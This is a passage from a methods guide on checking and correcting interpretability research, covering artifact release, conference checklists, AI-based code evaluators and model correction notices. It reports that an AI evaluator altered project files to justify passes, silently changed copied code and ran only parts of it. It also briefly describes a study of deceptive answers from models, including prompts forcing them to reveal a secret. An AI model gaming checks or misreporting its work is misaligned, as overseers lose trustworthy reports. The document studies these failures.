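Releasing raw records probably gives the most value for the least work, because readers can check them without a GPU. For example, the refusal group's script might make the same error as the one in the needless-questions study, which counted "ACTION: d1user" as a failure. Readers couldn't detect this from the two refusal rates alone, but they could find it in minutes if the group also published the model's replies.

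File size is rarely a good reason to withhold weights or activations. The rank-8 adapter in the earlier example has 65,536 parameters for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If it modifies 128 such matrices, it takes about 17 megabytes in a 16-bit format. The activations for 400 requests at one layer take another 3 megabytes. Both fit easily in the 100-megabyte file that NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit with a paper. The settings listed in the section on configuration belong in the same file, in a form the program reads, so that the paper reports the values the code uses.

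Safety is a better reason to withhold files. A vector that raises refusals when added also lowers them when subtracted, and the harmful requests may be dangerous to publish. The group can publish hashes of the withheld files and give the files to reviewers and to researchers who ask. This is weaker than open release because it depends on the group responding to requests, but it still allows others to check the results.

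Before publishing, the group should ask a colleague who didn't write the code to run it on a clean machine, using only the written instructions. Missing files and undeclared libraries usually show up within the first hour.

### What the NeurIPS checklist covers

NeurIPS requires every submission to include a checklist of 16 questions and rejects without review any paper that omits it. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each question and can add a short justification. Reviewers see the answers.

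One question is whether the paper comes with the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce its main results, including the exact command and environment. Authors may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Under another question, authors must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the work, and for a new algorithm a clear description can be enough. A clear description would not have helped with ROME, because its description was correct and the error was in the code.

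The checklist doesn't require a commit, a hash of the weights, or raw records, and it doesn't require anyone to run the code. It asks authors to say which version of an existing model or dataset they used, and whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments. They don't have to say what the unreported experiments found.

The evidence that checklists help is modest. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at language-processing conferences. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code. Those that did scored 8% higher on reproducibility, but reviewers assigned that score, so it reflects their opinion of the paper, not whether the code ran. Careful authors may also be more likely to release code. At NeurIPS 2019, a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, according to *Improving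 Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

In a trial at NeurIPS 2024, authors received comments from a language model on their draft checklist answers. One example comment in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) advised authors to state exactly where the paper describes the code and to plan for keeping the code available. This is sensible advice about documentation, but it can't show whether the code does what the paper describes.

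### What running the code reveals

The checking agent from the opening section, which Bai and colleagues call MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It receives a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the final report. For work by humans, Bai and colleagues extracted the plan and report from the paper. Separate agents then work through yes-or-no checklists in three areas:

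- Coherence. Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and does the code follow the plan? Is the effect large enough to matter, are the main choices justified, and does the report give some measure of uncertainty?
- Reproducibility. Does each block of code run and compute what the description says? An agent in a fresh session then repeats the experiment from the plan and code, without seeing the report, and another compares the two sets of results. Numbers have to agree within 5%.
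- Generalizability. Does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new example? The agent gets up to three attempts to find suitable ones.

Hiding the report from the agent that repeats the experiment is a good precaution, because an agent that knew the published answer could copy it or adjust its analysis until the numbers agreed.

Half of the 20 agent-written projects replicated known findings, such as GPT-2's circuit for identifying who received something in a sentence. The other half investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The ten human-written projects were published repositories, including ROME's.

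Some of the problems could not be seen in the written reports. One project's validation code checked only whether an answer was on a list, not whether it was right for the task. In a project on unanswerable questions, the report called the proposed circuit important, but in the validation results, switching it off had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. The human judge of that project had written only that the justification was insufficient.

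Reading the code can also show that a suspicion is unfounded. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, a human judge objected that the researcher had switched to a larger version of GPT-2 without explanation. The code had made the switch automatically, and only after the original model failed to load.

When the evaluator didn't have the code, or wasn't allowed to run it, it agreed with human experts 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. In both cases, it erred mainly by failing projects that deserved to pass. This is a reason to be suspicious of reproducibility concerns that a chatbot lists after reading only the paper.

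However, rerunning the code shows that the numbers come from it, but not that it implements the paper's equation. A rerun of ROME's original code would have reproduced the original numbers, fault included. One of MechEvalAgent's checklist items covers that second check, but Bai and colleagues don't mention the key mismatch in their paper, even though they tested the ROME repository.

### The limits of an AI judge

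The full evaluator's 80% agreement with human experts makes it look better than it is, because most checklist items were passes. About 20 items applied to each project, for roughly 600 verdicts in total, and the human experts found 87 failures. If each failure was one verdict, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time.

The failure counts are more informative. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had listed (77%) and reported another 51 that they had not. In one of the 20 it missed, a report gave +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone.

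Three of the paper's own authors served as the experts, with one judging each project. They gave the evaluator's reasoning more than 4.7 out of 5, so most of the extra 51 are probably real, though independent judges might have scored it lower.

The evaluator's behaviour is a bigger worry. In early runs it sometimes modified a project's source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. The team then restricted the evaluator's access to the files and tracked every change. Even so, when told to copy and rerun code exactly, it sometimes ran only selected functions or silently altered the copy. It also tended to resolve ambiguous cases in the project's favour.

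These faults make a failure verdict more useful than a pass. A person can quickly confirm or dismiss a failure because it usually comes with a file and a reason, whereas a pass from a lenient judge that may have changed the code is weak evidence that the project is sound.

NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submitted code with any language model the conference has not approved, which limits their ability to check the code with a language-model evaluator. Authors can run such an evaluator on their own work before submission, and anyone can once the code is public.

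### A proposal for continuous review

Corrections such as the one to ROME often reach only people who happen to read the right paper or forum thread. In a position paper at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, Lan and colleagues propose collecting them on an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, criticisms and partial findings at any time. The platform would complement peer review, which usually ends when a paper is published.

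Lan and colleagues expect useful habits to emerge from these discussions and become shared guidelines, which the community could revise as methods change. The platform would also record which claims depend on which. If someone refuted an assumption, the claims that rest on it would lose credibility, and the platform would warn people following those claims. To attract contributors, it would publicly credit people for replications and small corrections, much as GitHub profiles record contributions to software.

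As an example, they give a ten-step guide to checking an activation patching study. In their invented case, a model has to flag patients who may be having a heart attack. Most of the audit goes well. The auditors can rerun the code, and the main results hold up on new prompts. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had seemed important turn out to have no effect, and the central claim fails.

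Their main real-world evidence is the two contradictory papers on group operations. In one such operation, the network has to combine two elements, each a way of reordering five objects. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents the elements as matrices and composes them. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that it uses cosets, which are blocks of related elements.

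Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, returned to the same task and architecture and found structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices that Chughtai's team had noticed act by shuffling a small set of learned vectors. Wu and colleagues used this to build an account that covers both earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues then tested their explanation much more strictly than is usual. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of orderings, and running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee is weak or the program is slow. The program ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at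 least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

The case supports only part of the proposal. Lan and colleagues blame inconsistent methods for the contradiction, while Wu and colleagues point to overlooked structure and a lack of rigorous evaluation. Shared guidelines would not have revealed the missing structure, because finding it took new mathematical work. But requiring both teams to pass the same demanding test would have shown them much sooner that their accounts were incomplete. Even the newer account falls short of a 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues call it only "a step towards unifying" the earlier ones.

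Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. Their sample explanation met eight and failed two, because it did not include runs with several random seeds or an exploration of ties when removing components. The tool reads only text, and Bai and colleagues' report-only evaluator performed poorly, which is a good reason to rely on the tool only for reminders.

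Some researchers will object that the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage unusual work. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. That is reasonable, but getting people to take part is a harder problem. The platform doesn't exist yet, and the paper gives no estimate of what it would cost to run.

### Who would do the work

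Bai and colleagues found that human experts took an average of 3.35 hours to check a human-written repository, including trying to reproduce the results and test whether they generalise. MechEvalAgent took about one hour. At the human rate, checking 500 interpretability papers would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The field has several well-funded laboratories that could pay for this, but it is a lot to ask of unpaid reviewers with a deadline.

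Authors can check their own work with less effort than anyone else, but they are likely to repeat their own misunderstandings. Two groups could exchange repositories before submission, which takes each group about half a day.

People who build on a method have a much stronger motive to check it. Both groups that found ROME's fault were trying to understand why the method kept breaking models, and each published a paper on what they found. Few people have a similar reason to check a result that nobody uses, and a check that finds nothing wrong is hard to publish. Paid replication would fill this gap. Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to replicate interpretability and safety research and publish the code.

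A sensible division would have authors arrange for their code to be run on a clean machine, and conferences or funders pay experts to check the results that others rely on most, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would give the field its first trustworthy estimate of how often published results fail.

### An order of checks for a reviewer with three hours

Bai and colleagues' experts needed slightly more than three hours for a full check, so a reviewer with three hours has to choose what to check. The order below assumes that the refusal group has submitted its code and records. Reading comes before rerunning because a rerun would have missed the fault in ROME.

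1. Spend 15 minutes on the claim. Write down the headline claim and the number that carries it, here a rise in refusals from 10% to 31%. Check only what bears on that number.

2. Spend 15 minutes on the release. Start installing the software at the stated commit, and meanwhile compare the hashes of the base model and adapter with those in the paper. If the installation still fails after another half hour in the background, report the error message and continue with the steps that don't need the model.

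3. Spend 30 minutes on the raw records. Recompute the headline number, which should come from 20 refusals out of 200 without steering and 62 with it. Then read about 30 replies, including every one that the script couldn't parse, and see whether you agree with its scores.

4. Spend 45 minutes reading the code behind the number, with the paper's equation beside it. Follow each symbol and make sure that it refers to the same quantity everywhere. Look for an identity that must hold exactly. In ROME, $(W+\Delta)k$ must equal $v$ for the averaged key, and the original code fails this test. In the refusal study, setting $\alpha$ to zero must give the same replies as no steering at all.

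5. Spend 45 minutes rerunning a small part. Take 20 of the group's own requests, with and without steering, and compare your replies with the saved ones. Comparing only the rates would tell you little, since a rise from 2 refusals to 6 could easily be chance. Matching reply by reply is far more sensitive, because without random sampling nearly all the scores should agree.

6. Spend 20 minutes trying to break the result. Write a few harmless requests of your own, or replace the steering vector with a random one of the same length. So few requests can reveal only a large failure, but a large failure is what you most need to know about.

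7. Use the last 10 minutes to write down which commit you ran, what matched, what didn't, and what you left unchecked. The editor and the next reader can then tell a result that survived a test from one that nobody tested.

If the group submitted no code, the reviewer can still do the first step and should ask specifically for the commit and the raw records. Under the NeurIPS rules, their absence is usually not enough to reject the paper, but the reviewer can state in the review that the paper's main number is unchecked.

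## Correcting a result after an error is found

Suppose a reader downloads a merged checkpoint that the refusal group released, computes the merge check $c$ for each module, and gets 0 for every feed-forward layer because the merging script skipped those layers. The paper has been public for two months, so the group has to work out which results are wrong and then tell the people who have already read the paper.

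### The steps

1. Keep the faulty run. Copy the code, its outputs and the published tables to a place where nobody will overwrite them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, were glad they had. They studied probes that flag unsafe requests to models that read both images and text. Their code paired a list that had two entries per comparison with a list that had one, and stopped without an error at the end of the shorter list. As a result, it assigned comparisons to the wrong data splits. The fix changed the numbers only modestly, but the old tables had supported the paper's central conclusion and the new ones refuted it. The team could see this because it had kept both sets.

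2. Confirm the cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that two extractions of the same activations differed by as much as 370, although their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99. They ruled out the text of the requests, a simple shuffling of rows and the make-up of each batch. The saving code turned out to have reshaped a long list in the wrong order, so nearly every row held another sample's activations from another layer. A check on cosine similarity alone would have passed that file.

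3. List everything that depends on the fault. Search the code for scripts that read the faulty file, then search the text for sentences that use the numbers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes a "half-retraction" of its own. The body of the paper had withdrawn a comparison between 92.6% and 68.5%, because the two figures measured different things, while the abstract and a later section still stated it as fact. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) reports a similar slip in a manuscript written by AI agents, where a corrected interval appeared alongside a claim that the correction had made obsolete. The search should also cover captions, slides, announcements and the group's later papers.

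4. Rerun everything on the list, changing only the fault. If the group improves its refusal-counting script at the same time, nobody can tell which change moved the numbers. When there are two faults, repair each one separately as well as both together.

5. Put the old and new numbers side by side, and judge the new ones by the original pass criteria.

6. Decide what happens to each claim. It stands if the new numbers support the same sentence, narrows if the sentence needs a condition or a smaller number, and falls if nothing supports it any longer. Zhang and colleagues at first calculated that their probe was 543 times cheaper than a separate safety check, but they had taken the two timings at different batch sizes. At matched sizes the figure is 409, so "hundreds of times cheaper" stands. Their claim that the probe beats the safety check on every benchmark fell. They also list the results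 that remain valid, so that readers don't throw out the whole paper.

7. Put a notice where readers of the original will meet it.

### Clustering against sparse autoencoders

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, took most of these steps for a weekend experiment he had posted on a forum. SAEs reconstruct activations well, and he wanted to know whether this shows that activations really are combinations of features. He compared SAEs with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the average of its group. Clustering doesn't combine anything, so if it reconstructs activations as well as an SAE does, a good reconstruction is weak evidence for features.

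He used two layers of Pythia-70M and set the number of clusters equal to the number of features in the published SAEs, about 4,000 or 16,000. In the first version of the post, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance in the activations. Only SAEs that used more than 100 features at a time matched it.

Josh Engels tried to reproduce this and got 60%. When he switched to Heimersheim's formula he got 72%, which suggested that the formula was part of the problem. The formula didn't subtract the average activation, but fixing this made little difference to the comparison. The larger error was that Heimersheim had calculated explained variance one way for clustering and copied the SAEs' scores from a public website that calculated it another way. Adam Karvonen also helped find the errors. Heimersheim traced the website's definition to the code for *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues,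 2025), a set of tests for SAEs.

With one definition throughout, clustering explains 72–87% of the variance, which is comparable to the simplest SAEs and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim now thinks the result isn't evidence for or against SAEs. The best clustering score fell by only about 3 points, so the conclusion seems to have changed mainly because the SAEs' scores rose. A group that checked only its own corrected number might have decided that the claim was still correct.

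Heimersheim also tried clustering on random data and got 70–85%, though he warned that he hadn't checked that code. If the figure is right, a score in this range is poor evidence of structure in the activations.

At the top of the post, he added a note crediting both readers. He labelled one error minor and the other major, and moved the original text and plots to a comment under the words "no longer true".

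### Two definitions of explained variance

The usual measure of the unexplained share, $U_A$, is the variance-normalised error from the section on configuration: the total squared error divided by the total squared distance from the average. The other definition, in the same notation, computes a ratio for each of the $N$ activations and then averages the ratios:

$$U_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

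In both cases, the explained variance is 1 minus the unexplained share.

If four one-number activations are −10, −2, 2 and 10, their average is 0 and their squared distances from it add up to 208. If clustering reconstructs them as −7, −1, 1 and 7, the squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so $U_A = 20/208$, or about 10%. Dividing each squared error by its own activation's squared distance gives 0.09, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, and $U_B$ is their average, 17%. An SAE that reconstructs the activations as −7.5, −1.1, 1.1 and 7.5 is closer on all four.

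| Explained variance | Ratio of totals ($1-U_A$) | Average of ratios ($1-U_B$) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 90% | 83% |
| SAE | 93% | 87% |

The SAE scores higher than clustering under either definition. But someone who compares the clustering score from the first column (90%) with the SAE score from the second (87%) will wrongly conclude that clustering does better.

Heimersheim found that the two definitions are roughly proportional across a range of SAEs, so either can be used to rank SAEs. The average of ratios is more fragile because a single activation very close to the average can dominate it. For example, an activation with a distance of 0.1 and an error of 1 contributes a ratio of 100. One reader thought the second formula must be a bug.

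### A table that records what each correction changed

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether deceptive-looking answers from two open models come from a mechanism aimed at misleading someone. An appendix lists the study's deviations and corrections. Unlike an amendment log, the table pairs each issue with its resolution and its effect on interpretation. Four of the ten rows, in shortened form:

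| Issue | Resolution | Effect on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis matched records from different conditions | Reran it with matched records and withdrew one reading | A narrower result; the main finding is unchanged |
| A failed check had stopped the program from reporting one comparison | Reports the comparison anyway | Still no evidence about the factor in question |
| Models often revealed their answer while reasoning, before the measurement | Cut the text before that point and rescored it | The main contrast is still large |
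| The first run of a follow-up failed its checks | Kept it as a failed run and revised the test | The run supports nothing |

The withdrawn interpretation came from an experiment in which models had to pick a secret number and later report it. Some prompts used forceful wording to override the instruction to keep the number secret. In the corrected analysis, this wording changed the report mainly when the model had no established number.

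Most correction notes lack the third column, so a reader who learns that an analysis mismatched its records has to guess whether the paper's main finding still holds.

The table has gaps too. It lists the withdrawn reading only as "F13", a label the paper doesn't explain, so someone who had relied on that reading might not recognise it. It also leaves out both the uncorrected and the corrected figures. The main text gives the corrected figures for the revealed answers, where telling the model which deceptive tactic to use, on top of a motive to deceive, raised its preference for concealment by 36 percentage points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The paper omits the uncorrected figures, so readers can't compare the two. Shkolnikov's repository describes each discarded collection but doesn't include the record files. Zhang and colleagues release their superseded scripts, which makes it easier for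 an outsider to check what a correction did.

### A complete result that lost its standing

Sometimes the error is in how the researcher ran the experiment, even though the numbers may be sound. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about chains of relations, then tested whether a probe could read an answer from the model's activations before the model had learned to give it. An early version of the experiment produced all the results needed for a paper, including a p-value, but it ran while an explicit halt was in force. Lam-Muir attributes this to misidentifying a process and says the check meant to identify it could not have done so.

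Lam-Muir permanently withdrew the earlier run's confirmatory status and rebuilt the experiment on an independent set of items. The new probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a baseline that uses only how common each answer is (p = 0.013). He adds that this later success does not restore the earlier run's status.

Researchers who can decide afterwards whether a halt counted will be tempted to keep the runs they like. This is a reason to discard every run made during a halt, though doing so may seem too strict, since running during a halt doesn't make a number wrong. Cancelling only the disappointing runs also raises the chance of a false positive, just as a second try on the same held-out requests does. Lam-Muir describes the run he gave up as attractive, so he gained no second chance by repeating it.

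New test items were probably easy to make in his artificial setting. But a group whose data took a year to collect could reasonably report such a run as exploratory and give the reason.

### Checking good news as hard as bad

Authors tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes this habit in computing research, where people check every step of an experiment that contradicts their hypothesis but readily accept one that confirms it. If bugs are as likely to favour a hypothesis as to count against it, authors with this habit will fix more of the errors that count against it and leave more of the favourable ones in print.

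Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested part of this in a randomised experiment with applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. Applicants read about six real trials that had all found benefits, then analysed data from an invented school programme whose true effect was close to zero. The data file coded missing test scores as 99. Applicants who left the 99s in found that the programme either helped or did harm, depending on which version of the data they had received.

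Among applicants for whom overlooking the 99s would produce the expected benefit, 7.8% noticed them at the first opportunity. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised this rate by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth.

The evidence for this difference is suggestive at best. The preregistered comparison gave a difference of 1.0 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.61. They thought of the more precise estimate after running the experiment, and its p-value is 0.051. They also tested surprise, and conjecture that the finding extends to results that researchers *want*.

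Even if the estimate is right, a gap that small would hardly bias a literature. If half of all errors were flattering, and authors caught 7.8% of those and 9.2% of the rest, about 50.4% of the uncaught errors would be flattering. But a research team, unlike a job applicant, can spend weeks looking for the cause of a bad result. If the team catches 60% of unflattering errors and 20% of flattering ones, two-thirds of the uncaught errors will be flattering. Nobody has measured those rates for interpretability researchers. It may be more worrying that over 90% of the applicants in the experiment missed the error at first, whichever result it gave.

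The remedy is to fix the list of checks before the result is known and run all of them on every result. Three further habits help with favourable ones:

- Ask what you would check if the result had the opposite sign, and check that.
- Give the code to a colleague with the conditions relabelled A and B, so that the colleague doesn't know which outcome you want.
- Compare how much data each condition lost. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a length limit cut off replies mainly in one arm of the experiment. It raised no error, passed all the automatic checks, and could have created a difference between the arms by itself.

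Heimersheim describes himself as somewhat sceptical of SAEs, and his first result fit that view. Engels had reason to doubt the result because he had previously run a similar comparison on GPT-2, in which a small SAE beat clustering by 95% to 87%. Showing a favourable result to someone who expects the opposite is an easy way to get it the scrutiny that a bad result would have received anyway.

### Where later readers will see the correction

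| Channel | Who is likely to see it | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New preprint version | Anyone who follows an ordinary link, which opens the latest version | People who saved the old PDF, and people who don't compare versions |
| Forum edit | Later visitors, if the note is at the top | Earlier readers, and anyone who knows the post from a quotation |
| Repository note | People who are about to run the code | People who only read the paper |
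| Journal erratum | Readers on the journal's own page, and users of databases that link the two | Readers of the preprint or of a copy on the author's website |

These entries are judgements based on how each channel works, not on counts of readers.

A new preprint version is probably the best choice for interpretability, because so much of the field reads preprints, but it works only if the first page mentions the correction. If the new version replaces 86% with 71% without saying so, two contradictory papers remain in circulation and readers can't tell which is right. Forum edits are faster, and the readers who found the error can confirm the fix in the comments. However, most forum pages show only the current text, so old comments may dispute numbers that no longer appear, unless the author keeps the old numbers, as Heimersheim did.

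Corrections in repository notes are the easiest to overlook. OpenAI put its notice about the wrong GELU in the project's README file, where someone who read only the article on neuron explanations would not have seen it. An erratum is the most formal record and usually the slowest, and it may never be added to the preprint. The repair to ROME had the further problem that other people published it in their own papers.

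A group that finds an error in its result can put the same short notice everywhere the original appeared, on the same day, and write directly to researchers whose papers build on the result. They have the most to lose from the error and may not look at the original again.

### A model notice

The refusal group ran its main steering test on the unmerged adapter, so the fault in its merging script can't have affected that test. The group merged the adapter for two other tests because they ran in a tool that accepts only ordinary checkpoints. All the numbers in this example are invented.

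| Test on the merged medical model | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 200 harmful requests, no edit | 92% | 90% |
| Same requests, refusal direction removed | 86% | 71% |
| Added refusals of harmless requests, vector at its natural size | 2 points | 3 points |

Removing the direction now costs 19 points instead of 6, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 27. The sentence "removing the direction left most refusals of harmful requests in place" stands. The statement that the group has no good evidence that the model normally depends on the direction no longer does. The new result is more interesting than the old one, which is a reason to distrust it, so a colleague who hadn't seen the numbers repeated the merge and the test. The group puts this notice on the first page of the new version, at the top of its forum post and in the README:

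> **Correction, 14 March: the model relies on the refusal direction more than we reported.** Our merging script skipped the feed-forward modules of the medical adapter, so the merged checkpoint contained only part of the fine-tuning. A reader found this by comparing the weights module by module. Removing the refusal direction lowers refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 71%, not from 92% to 86% as we reported. Removing any of 19 random directions lowers them by at most 3 points. We withdraw the statement that "we have no good evidence that the model normally depends on it". The model appears to depend on it in part, although it still refuses most harmful requests without it. At its natural size, the vector adds 3 points to refusals of harmless requests, not 2, which we still consider a small effect. The main result, a rise in refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 31%, used the unmerged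 adapter. We reran it and got the same replies. Copies of the merged checkpoint downloaded before 14 March need to be replaced, and any analysis that used them needs to be repeated. The README gives the hashes of both files. The faulty checkpoint, its outputs and the old script remain in the repository under the tag "merge-error".
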